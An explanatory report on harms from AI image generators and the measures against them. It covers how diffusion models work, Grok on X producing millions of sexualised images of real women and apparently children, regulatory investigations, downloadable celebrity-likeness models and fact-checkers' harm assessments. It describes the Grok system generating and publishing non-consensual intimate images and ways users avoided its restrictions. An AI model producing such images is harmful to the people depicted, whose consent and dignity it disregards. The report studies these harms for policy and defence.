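# Deepfakes, misinformation and loss of trust from AI image generators, and the measures against them

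## Image generators, the harms attributed to them and the measures proposed

An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures from a written request, a photograph or both. People use these models for advertisements, slides, illustrations and jokes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), its release notice of 4 November, that its users were making 4 billion images a week. It had reported a little over 3 billion two months earlier, in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

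The same models can put a real person into a scene that never happened. Most of the worry about them comes from that ability, and much of the argument depends on a few words that people use loosely.

### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and misinformation

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI that looks authentic but falsely shows a real person, place or event. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user and his followers swapped celebrities' faces onto the bodies of pornographic actors. In their review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) call a picture a deepfake if it is plausible enough to create a false impression of who did what, when or where, and if AI materially helped to make it. They place edits on a scale. Colour correction leaves the content of a news photograph unchanged, erasing a banner or thinning out a crowd changes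 the impression of a real event, and a face swap shows a person doing something they never did. The point at which a retouched picture becomes a deepfake is a matter of judgement, and it differs between laws.

A cheapfake is misleading content made without AI. The most common kind is probably an old photograph with a false caption, which is free to make and has no altered pixels for software to detect. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent, and disinformation is the kind that people spread to mislead. The same picture can be disinformation when its maker posts it and only misinformation when a relative who believes it passes it on. A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude picture of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, whether it comes from a camera or from AI.

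### How a generator makes a picture

The makers of the leading commercial generators publish little about their design, but two technical reports from 2026 describe other models in detail. Both models were trained on pictures paired with descriptions. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes how researchers at MOSI Intelligence, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University gathered about 5 billion images from public collections, then removed duplicates and pictures that a detector judged to be AI-made, which left about 3 billion. Another AI model then wrote new captions in short, medium and long versions. Where a picture had both original and new captions, training used the new ones four times as often. Alibaba's Qwen team, in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), put its collection through eight filters, including one for sexual and other inappropriate images. The MOSS-Image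 team added no such filter and relied on the checks that the compilers of one source collection had already run.

From these pairs a neural network learns to remove noise. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, gives the standard recipe, known as diffusion. The training program takes a clean picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\varepsilon$$

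The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises, so a low $t$ gives a slightly grainy picture and a high $t$ gives something close to static. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.25$, for instance, the picture has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87. The network estimates the noise in the mixture. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, repeating this at random noise levels.

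To make a new picture, the software runs this process in reverse. It starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts part of the estimate and repeats. Early diffusion models needed about a thousand steps. The Qwen team's full model takes 40, and a compressed version that the team trained to imitate it takes 4.

The written request steers every step. A language model turns the text into numbers, which go into the network together with the noisy picture. During training the caption is blank some of the time (a tenth of the time for Qwen-Image-2.0), so the same network can estimate noise both with a request $c$ and with none, written $\varnothing$. At generation time the software computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

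$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

A larger $w$ gives sharper pictures that stick more closely to the text, at some cost in realism once $w$ gets high.

Most current diffusion models do all of this on a compressed code and convert the code to pixels only at the end. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 16, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. That is about a twelfth of the numbers in the original, so generation takes much less computation. A rival design, the autoregressive model, produces a picture piece by piece in sequence, much as a chatbot produces a sentence.

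Editing an uploaded photograph needs only a small change to the diffusion method. The software compresses the photograph into the same kind of code and gives it to the network with the written instruction, and the network uses both as it removes noise from a new picture. The Qwen team trained its model to do this with examples that pair a source picture and an instruction with the desired result. These examples made up a tenth of the training material early on and three tenths later. A final round of training rewarded the model for leaving regions outside the edit unchanged and for preserving the facial details that identify a person.

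Customers want image editors to preserve faces, since a family portrait with a new background is useless if the faces change. Microsoft AI, in *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, promises that people will stay recognisable when their pose, expression or viewpoint changes, and OpenAI advertised its September model as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos. Sexual deepfakes require the same ability, and no developer can train a model to preserve faces for one purpose only, so any restriction has to come by other means.

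The older way to generate a particular person's face is to adapt the model to it. Someone who has the model's files trains it further on a few pictures of that person, usually captioned with a made-up word as the person's name, and then uses the word in a request to produce the face. Gazis and colleagues note that the adapted model stays too close to its training pictures and tends to fail at unfamiliar angles or in unfamiliar light. Editors that can preserve a likeness from a single uploaded picture make adaptation unnecessary for many purposes, but it is still the method for someone who wants many consistent pictures of one victim or wants to avoid a company's filters.

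### From face swaps to the generators of 2026

The face-swapping software of 2017 could put one person's face on another in existing footage, but it could not invent a scene. One network, the encoder, reduced any face to a compact code for pose and expression, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilt one particular person's face from such a code. Running an actor's footage through a celebrity's decoder produced the celebrity's face with the actor's expressions. A good result often required hours of footage of the target. By January 2018, a desktop program called FakeApp let people who could not write code use the method.

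Text-to-image generators reached the public in 2022, and Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* measures how they have changed since. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, shows people two images made from the same prompt, collects their votes and computes Elo ratings from them, as in chess. The table shows some of the ratings from late September 2026.

| Model | Released | Access | Rating |
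|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | open-weight | 455 |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | hosted | 776 |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | hosted | 890 |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | hosted | 1010 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | hosted | 1100 |
| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | hosted | 1171 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | open-weight | 1035 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | hosted | 1195 |

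Under the usual Elo formula, the 740-point gap between the top and bottom ratings means that voters would prefer the 2022 model to the top-rated one in about one of every seventy comparisons. The votes measure which picture people like better, not whether they would take it for a photograph.

Newer models have come out since that list. On 29 November 2026, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst ranked first in the art category of Arena (2026), another ranking by blind votes, four points ahead of its successor, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 ranked further down.

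Garbled lettering gave away AI pictures for years, until Google's Nano Banana Pro rendered text cleanly in November 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025). The MOSS-Image team tested generators on passages averaging about 1,340 characters, roughly a page of print. GPT Image 2 reproduced 99% of the text and the team's own model 96%, compared with 65% for an open-weight Qwen model from December 2025 and 12% for FLUX.2. Several models can now produce a fake letter or screenshot with correct spelling, so advice to look for misspelt signs is out of date.

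### Hosted and open-weight models

The "access" column in the table matters more for safety than the ratings do. A hosted model runs on its company's servers, so every request and finished picture passes through the company's systems. The company can refuse a request, check a picture before delivering it, add a watermark, close an account, or change the rules for all users at once. The company or a regulator decides whether it does any of this.

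An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and change. After that, the publisher cannot see how the model is used or withdraw the copy. If the publisher ships a filter as a separate program, the user can delete it. Changing the model itself is also common. For example, the Artificial Analysis list includes faster variants of the open-weight models FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.0 that another company, Fal, made and published. Many people use open-weight models through a website, whose operator can filter requests just as OpenAI can, but the operator of a site that exists to undress people in photographs has no reason to do so.

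A determined misuser can avoid the restrictions on hosted models by using an open-weight model, at some loss of quality. Artificial Analysis rated the best open-weight model of September 2026, Qwen-Image-2.1, 160 points below the leader, which means that voters would prefer its picture to the leader's in a little more than one comparison in four. Its rating of 1035 is about the same as that of the best hosted model of a year before (Seedream 4.0, at 1028), so by this measure open-weight models run about a year behind. A restriction that works only on hosted models therefore probably delays a skilled misuser's access to a given level of quality by about a year. It does more against the many people who would use whatever is already on their phone.

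### Four harms

Sexual and other deepfakes harm the person shown, because a generator can turn an ordinary photograph into a convincing picture of that person naked or in another invented situation, as users of the chatbot Grok did with pictures of real people. Misinformation deceives its audience, because a realistic picture makes a false claim look supported by evidence, and people share it before anyone has checked it. Privacy breaches can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model may memorise photographs from its training data and reproduce a real person's picture on request. Simply knowing that fakes are easy to make also leads people to trust genuine pictures less as proof.

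Gazis and colleagues divide that last harm into two parts. One is a general drift in which authentic recordings become easier to dismiss over time. The other is the liar's dividend, the advantage a particular person gains by calling genuine evidence fake, and it requires no AI picture.

The four harms need different remedies. Even a perfect AI label does not help a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her, because the image harms her even if they know it is fake. Removing the image does help her, but removal would do little to stop a politician from denying that a genuine recording is real.

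### Where the measures act

Developers can limit what a generator produces by keeping explicit images out of the training data, refusing certain requests and checking finished images. If they release the model's weights, only the choice of training data still restricts people who run their own copies, and those users can partly undo it by training the model further on explicit images.

Other measures add information to the image file. Content Credentials attach a cryptographically signed record of an image's origin and edits, while a watermark such as Google's SynthID hides a signal in the picture. Both depend on the generator's maker adopting them. An unmarked picture may be a genuine photograph or come from a model whose user switched the marking off.

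Platforms can act on a picture whatever its source. They can run a detector, which estimates from the image alone whether AI made it, or use hash matching, which finds copies of a known image by comparing short codes computed from it. They can also remove images that users report. These measures apply only once a picture exists, and detectors miss some AI images and flag some real ones. Detectors also become less reliable over time. Gazis and colleagues describe an arms race in which generators improve and the compression that platforms apply to uploads alters the traces that detectors look for. They also argue that generating a picture takes fewer resources than authenticating one, so they want detection combined with provenance and legal duties.

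The main measure aimed at viewers is a label saying that AI made or altered the image. Others are fact-checks and lessons in spotting fakes. Labels depend on marks and detectors, so they can be missing or wrong when those fail, and they only work if people notice and believe them.

Laws can require any of these steps or punish failure to take them. The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI-made images to be marked and disclosed as such. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request. Some governments have also acted against tools that produce nude pictures of real people. Laws can also be enforced against users of open-weight models, who are not subject to any company's filters, if the police can identify them.

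This section covers the Grok episode, misinformation, distrust of real evidence and photographs recovered from models, and then the measures against such harms, including Content Credentials, watermarks, detection, and laws on labelling and removal.

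## Sexual images of real people made with Grok, and the safeguards it lacked

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has its own account on X, the social network that xAI also owned at the time of these events. When a user writes to Grok in a public post, it replies with a public post, which can contain a picture. According to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people on 29 December 2025. Many used it to undress women and children in the images.

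### How it spread and how X responded

Use of the feature took off on 31 December, when Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a report for The New York Times, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seem to have been ordinary users of the site. On 5 January, one woman wrote about a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement on the site and did not mention the images.

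X at first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January its Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But the company's own software made the pictures and its own account published them, so the warning suited X less than it would a social network that only hosts what users upload.

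On 9 January (8 January in the Times's account), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell a lot, but paying users kept the feature, and free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, uses this to illustrate a general problem with models that have several interfaces, where restricting one leaves the others open.

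On 14 January X went further and announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This time the rule covered paying users too, as Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* noted. About a week later Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account no longer met most requests for bikini pictures, though it still changed women's clothes in other ways. The rule did not cover the app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

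The existing images were removed slowly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in a sample of Grok's output, and 29 of them were still public on X on 15 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, an image file sometimes stayed available at its own web address after the post was deleted.

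Several countries banned Grok over the episode, LexisNexis reported, and the governments of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations.

### Two counts of the images

The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI tool to help sort them, and a spokesperson told South West Londoner (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*) that people had also reviewed the sample by hand. An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images (65%) met this definition, and that 101 of those appeared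 to show children. Applying these rates to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

A sample this large pins down the 65% very well. Chance alone would move the 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children rests on far fewer cases. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X, and a count of rare cases varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of roughly its own square root, which is about 10 here. The usual 95% range is therefore

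$$101 \pm 1.96\sqrt{101} \approx 81 \text{ to } 121,$$

and multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images.

That range accounts only for random sampling error. It leaves out mistakes in judging who is a child, which could matter more because the cases are so rare. If reviewers or software wrongly put one in a thousand of the other images into this group, that would add about 20 false cases to the sample, a fifth of the total. Missed cases would make the figure too low. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, an opinion piece based on her own legal study of X, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, not its lower end, and the CCDH's definition includes swimwear, so some of these images may not legally count as child sexual abuse images.

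Conger and colleagues worked separately from the CCDH. They used two AI models to examine 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women and the other judged whether an image was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% of the images were probably sexualised pictures of women, which comes to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images that an analytics company, Tweet Binder, had found for the nine days. The Times called its estimate conservative, and it left out men and children, so it does not conflict much with the CCDH's 3 million. The CCDH is not neutral about X, since Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research (a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January), so it helps that a newspaper using a different method also reached a figure in the millions.

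Neither number is a count of victims. The CCDH did not look at the requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented people that Grok made from text descriptions. It also includes pictures that people made of themselves, such as Musk's bikini picture, which fits the definition, and cannot separate them from pictures made against someone's will. Both counts cover only what Grok's account posted on X, so they miss images that users made privately in the app or on the website.

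I don't expect better data on consent to change the basic conclusion about scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest earlier sites for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to researchers the Times cites. Even if only a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images were non-consensual edits of real photographs, Grok would have published about four times as many items in nine days, though videos and still images are not equivalent.

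### The investigations of X

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, X must assess the risk of illegal content appearing on its service, take proportionate steps to keep British users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once aware of it. Illegal content includes intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the regulator's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site. After X announced its restrictions on Grok, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but kept the investigation open, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

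The Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It mostly does not cover a chatbot that makes a picture for one user without searching the internet. If the picture is pornographic, the service must check users' ages, but the Act does not otherwise regulate the making of the picture. Ofcom (2026) therefore announced on 3 February that it could investigate X for spreading the images but not the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones. It was still questioning xAI and considering whether to investigate the company under the age-check rules for pornography. Those rules would not stop adults from using the Grok app or website to make sexual images of real people.

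The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law in Britain, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February, partly to establish whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data. Three days later it became a crime there to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it.

Ofcom's own case has moved slowly. In February and March its researchers tested X and Grok using accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory actions. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints about it. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts with unverified ages could reach pornography on X. X had fixed this, so Ofcom set aside its child protection questions without making findings on them.

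The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had broken the law. Ofcom's case record, however, shows that on the same date it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any final ruling. According to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told members of parliament on 20 October that the regulator had not known what Grok's feature did until it investigated.

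On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that these duties come from Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms must look for the risks their services create and act on them before harm occurs, so the Commission does not have to show that X broke the law over any particular image.

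Vergnolle's study of X's paperwork suggests that the Commission has a fairly strong case. X has published three annual risk reports under the Act, and none of them assessed Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system, and that a platform should not be able to choose which of its integrated services to report on, though X might answer that Grok is a separate product. When she wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened the case, it had not reached a decision. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect that week, and she doubts that new rules are more useful than enforcing existing ones.

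The News International, citing Reuters, reported that in tests Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user wrote that the person had not consented. The article does not date the tests, so they may not describe how Grok behaves now. Commercial pressure may also have had some effect. Apple and Google left Grok in their app stores in January despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other nonprofits, but in April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove it.

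### Safeguards inside an image generator

A company that runs a hosted model can intervene at several points between collecting training pictures and delivering a result.

A developer can start by removing explicit pictures from the training data, so that the model learns little about how to draw naked bodies. This is worth doing, since Ding and colleagues note that large public collections such as LAION-5B have contained pornography and known images of child sexual abuse. But the same paper cites research in which models could still generate abuse images after developers had filtered the data. Filtering would also have done little about most of what happened on X, because a model learns what swimwear looks like from ordinary photographs.

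The company can check each request before the model generates an image. The simplest check looks for forbidden words, but it misses requests phrased differently. A better one uses another AI model to judge the text and the uploaded image together, because "put her in a bikini" is an ordinary request for a cartoon but a harmful one for a photograph of a classmate.

A company can also check the finished picture before anyone sees it. This catches harmful results however the user worded the request, though it also wrongly blocks some pictures. The Times's analysis is decent evidence that such a check was feasible for Grok, because three reporters, using two AI models and some manual review, found large numbers of sexualised pictures of women that Grok had already posted.

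Finally, the company can restrict what the model does with a real person's likeness. Software cannot tell from a photograph whether the subject consents, and the person uploading it may be the subject, a friend or a stalker. A company can avoid guessing by refusing to sexualise any photograph of a real person, although this prevents some legitimate uses. X adopted roughly this rule for Grok's account on 14 January, sixteen days after launching the feature, so the restriction was evidently possible to build.

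It is harder to say which of these safeguards Grok had at launch. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. People suing xAI allege that it left out "industry-standard guardrails" and trained its model on child sexual abuse material, but the courts have not settled these claims. Grok's output is better evidence. Any checks on requests and results in early January let through well over a million sexualised pictures in nine days.

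X and xAI did not answer the Times's questions. In its January statement, X wrote that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and pointed to the new restrictions.

A Wired investigation cited by Ding and colleagues found that users of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had also altered photographs to strip women down to bikinis, so other companies' filters fail too. Much of the difference between Grok and these tools was probably distribution. A ChatGPT user has to save such a picture and post it somewhere, whereas Grok published the picture itself, often in a reply that the woman and her followers could see. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told the Times that earlier tools for undressing people had never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform.

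### Why these safeguards do not bind open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model escapes all of these safeguards except the choice of training data. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, measured one result of this by counting the publicly downloadable models that people had adapted to generate images of a particular real person.

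The researchers began with Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, where uploaders describe their models with tags. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", almost all of them for making photorealistic pictures of one named person. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The models came from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom had posted 975 models. Not all of the subjects were famous. More than a thousand models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of these depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. Some uploaders wrote that they had needed as few as 20 pictures of the person to make a model.

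The researchers labelled 15,349 variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 of these were meant to depict real people, 96% of whom were women. Flux, released in August 2024, was especially popular for this purpose, and by December 44% of the add-on models for Flux on Civitai targeted a real person.

The study does not show how many sexual images people made with these models. The researchers generated none themselves, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what users make on their own computers. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and very few had openly explicit tags, perhaps because uploaders wanted to avoid breaking the site's rules. Download counts also do not measure the number of victims, since one person may download dozens of models and barely use them, while another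 may make thousands of pictures with one. The counts leave out models that people trade privately, and they stop at the end of 2024. Open-weight models have improved considerably since then.

Websites that host these models can still limit them, and Civitai's enforcement seems to work when the company makes a clear rule and acts on it. Civitai banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model designed to produce them. The company also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. For adults, it prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit the models that could make them, and it ended up hosting tens of thousands of those models.

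A site cannot recall copies of a model that users have already downloaded. Civitai banned models of real people in April 2025, according to Ding and colleagues, and the news site 404 Media then found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them again to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited content that depicts people without their consent. Ding and colleagues also point out that the apps and websites that sell "undressing" as a service generally do not disclose which model they run, so it is hard to trace the harm to a developer who could have prevented it.

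### What victims suffer

Ding and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that people depicted in such images suffer psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm. They also describe a chilling effect, in which victims withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. This effect can also reach people who have not yet been targeted. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students remove their photographs from yearbooks, because a yearbook portrait is enough to make a deepfake.

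Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that 99% of sexual deepfakes depict women and girls, close to the 96% they found among adapted models. Powerful women are also targets. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, found tens of thousands of non-consensual intimate images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

Figures for how many young people are affected are less reliable. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school and 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" one. Hearing about such an image is much more common than appearing in one, and the British wording could include teenagers who had only seen one. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report that puts the number of affected students worldwide at about 600, in nearly 90 schools. That is almost certainly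 far below the true total, since many victims never tell anyone and others never find out.

### Whether a picture can wrong someone without harming them

Most of the harm described so far depends on somebody seeing the picture. The philosophy paper *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) argues that making the picture can be a serious wrong even if nobody sees it, or if everyone who sees it knows it is fake and the person shown never learns that it exists.

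Kirkpatrick's paper challenges the view that deepfakes are wrong only when they cause or amount to harm. That view gives sensible answers in most real cases. Under it, sexual deepfakes that wreck a career are wrong, while an openly labelled deepfake in a lesson on manipulated media is acceptable. To test the view, Kirkpatrick uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Carl Öhman, in which one person makes a pornographic deepfake from another's public photographs. The technology guarantees that the subject will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the deepfake or know about it, so it causes no distress, blackmail or damage to anyone's reputation. If making it is still wrong, something other than harm must make it wrong.

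One reply from defenders of the harm view is that the maker comes to see the subject as a sexual object, and that this harms her. Kirkpatrick answers with a case in which an algorithm picks victims at random and the maker never learns who they are or looks at the results. The victims' lives go no worse, yet the act still seems wrong. Öhman explains the wrong by arguing that such pictures belong to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this accounts for much of how serious the problem is, but thinks it cannot be the whole explanation, because most people would say that a rich, powerful man in the same position had also been wronged.

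Kirkpatrick argues instead that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their own image, and that this interest matters apart from any benefit it brings. Kirkpatrick compares this to trespass. Someone who walks through your house while you are away, touches nothing and leaves no trace has still wronged you, because it was up to you whether to let them in. In the same way, a deepfake uses a person's face and body as raw material for acts that she never performed or agreed to. A sexual fantasy is different because it stays in someone's imagination, while a deepfake uses data that identifies a person to build a new representation of her. Kirkpatrick also allows for artistic depiction.

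The argument depends on the reaction that the private case is wrong, and Kirkpatrick admits that some people do not share it. They may see a picture that nobody will ever see as just a more vivid fantasy. Kirkpatrick calls this a stalemate and offers the account to those who already think the act is wrong. A harm theorist can accept that the imaginary case is harmless and still want to ban private deepfakes, because no real technology can guarantee that a file will never leak. The two views therefore agree about most policies.

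If sexual images of real people are wrong only because of the harm they cause, a generator could reasonably allow private ones as long as it kept them from spreading, and X's decision to restrict Grok's public account but not the app would be a partial solution. If people have authority over their own image, making the picture is already wrong, and keeping it out of public view does not fix that. British law since February 2026 fits the second view better, because it punishes making or requesting such an image whether or not anyone shares it.

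## AI-made misinformation assessed by British fact-checkers

Unlike a sexual deepfake, a false news picture usually does harm only if people believe it and act on that belief. To measure the damage, researchers therefore need evidence about who believed a fake and what those people were able to do, as well as a count of the fakes.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, and the University of Westminster tried to collect such evidence with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026 and judged what harm each checked item could cause. The main results cover still images, videos, fabricated audio and false statements from chatbots together.

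### How the fact-checkers chose the 112 items

Full Fact had no tag for AI content during this period. The researchers searched its website for words such as "AI" and "artificial", watched for new articles until the end of March 2026, and added some that Full Fact's internal records linked to AI. They then removed false matches by hand.

An item qualified if the fact check raised the possibility that AI had played a part. In 33 cases the fact-checkers concluded unequivocally that it had, and in 13 more they wrote that AI was "almost certainly" involved or used similar wording. In the other 66 they were less sure or did not directly assess whether AI was involved, so some of these items may be fakes made with ordinary software.

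Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that the set is also not a random sample of AI content. Full Fact picks claims that touch on public debate, could affect people's lives, have spread widely or make good teaching examples, and it also checks some that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged. It drops many inquiries that reach no clear answer. The published checks therefore lean towards claims that can be proved false.

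For pictures, this probably means the best fakes are missing. The most common evidence of AI use, noted for 68 of the 112 items, was a glitch such as an extra limb in an image or an unnatural pause in a recording. A picture with no visible mistakes is harder to prove fake, so it is less likely to appear in a published fact check, and generators make fewer such mistakes every year.

### How the harm model works

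Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the study's lead author, developed the harm model at Westminster between 2021 and 2024. He compared 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, looking for differences between those that had led to harm and similar ones that had not. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines a harm as an objectively verifiable, substantive injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. Illness, violence, distorted public policy and business losses qualify, but a false belief or a moment of anger does not.

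A claim has potential for harm under the model only if two conditions hold. Earlier research must show that claims of that kind have contributed to such harm before, and there must be evidence that the conditions for it exist this time. To judge the second condition, a fact-checker works through three questions:

- Would someone who believed the claim come away with a substantively false understanding? A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane is only narrowly inaccurate, because the reader still learns correctly that a plane crashed and how many people died.
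- Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question? Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, and it took only one of them to attack the place. Changing the result of an election takes thousands of believers who act.
- Do those believers have both the capacity and the motivation to act, either now or after seeing similar claims many times?

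Fact-checkers judge whether people believe a claim mostly from comments and other reactions online. Without such evidence, they consider how plausible and easy to understand the claim is, whether it fits a story people have already heard, how strongly it stirs emotion and how credible its source seems. A few claims can do harm even if nobody believes them. For example, a false story about a traumatised person can damage that person's mental health.

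One still image in the set appears to show Iranian soldiers leading American servicemen away from a crashed stealth bomber. One of the soldiers has three hands. A fact-checker applying the model to this image would probably find the question about understanding easy to answer, since anyone who believed the image would think Iran had captured an American crew.

How many people must believe the picture for it to cause harm depends on which harm the fact-checker is considering. One believer could be enough to lead to an attack on somebody in Britain, while shifting British opinion about a war would take many thousands. The picture is easy to understand, likely to stir strong feelings, and consistent with a war that was already in the news. The third hand makes it less plausible, but only to viewers who look closely.

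The verdict would probably depend on whether the image could lead people to act. Most British viewers can do little about a captured crew beyond voting, protesting or sharing the picture, and a single picture rarely moves anyone to do any of these. A fact-checker could reasonably conclude that the image has little potential for immediate harm but might contribute slightly to a change in attitudes if people kept seeing others like it. Another careful fact-checker could reach a different verdict on the same evidence.

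It is harder to judge whether a fake harms viewers' understanding when it illustrates something real. Full Fact also checked a widely shared fake image that purported to show the funeral of children killed in a missile strike in Iran. If the children did die and were buried, a viewer who trusts the image has a largely correct idea of what happened. By the standard of the air crash example, the image could count as narrowly inaccurate. Many people would still call it a serious deception, and opponents could use it to cast doubt on the deaths.

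Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that getting consistent judgements from different people and organisations is difficult, and he wants independent researchers to compare the model's forecasts with what happens afterwards. Fact-checkers have tried the model in Europe, Africa and the Middle East since 2024. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* reports that University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers evaluated a six-month trial and found that the model helped fact-checkers focus on the most urgent claims. This finding is not evidence that the claims rated harmful went on to cause harm.

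### How many of the items could cause harm

Cunliffe-Jones and his co-authors judged 94 of the 112 items (83.9%) to be substantively false or misleading and the other 18 to be only narrowly inaccurate. Full Fact mostly publishes checks of claims that prove false, so a high share was almost inevitable, and the figure does not show what share of AI pictures online mislead people.

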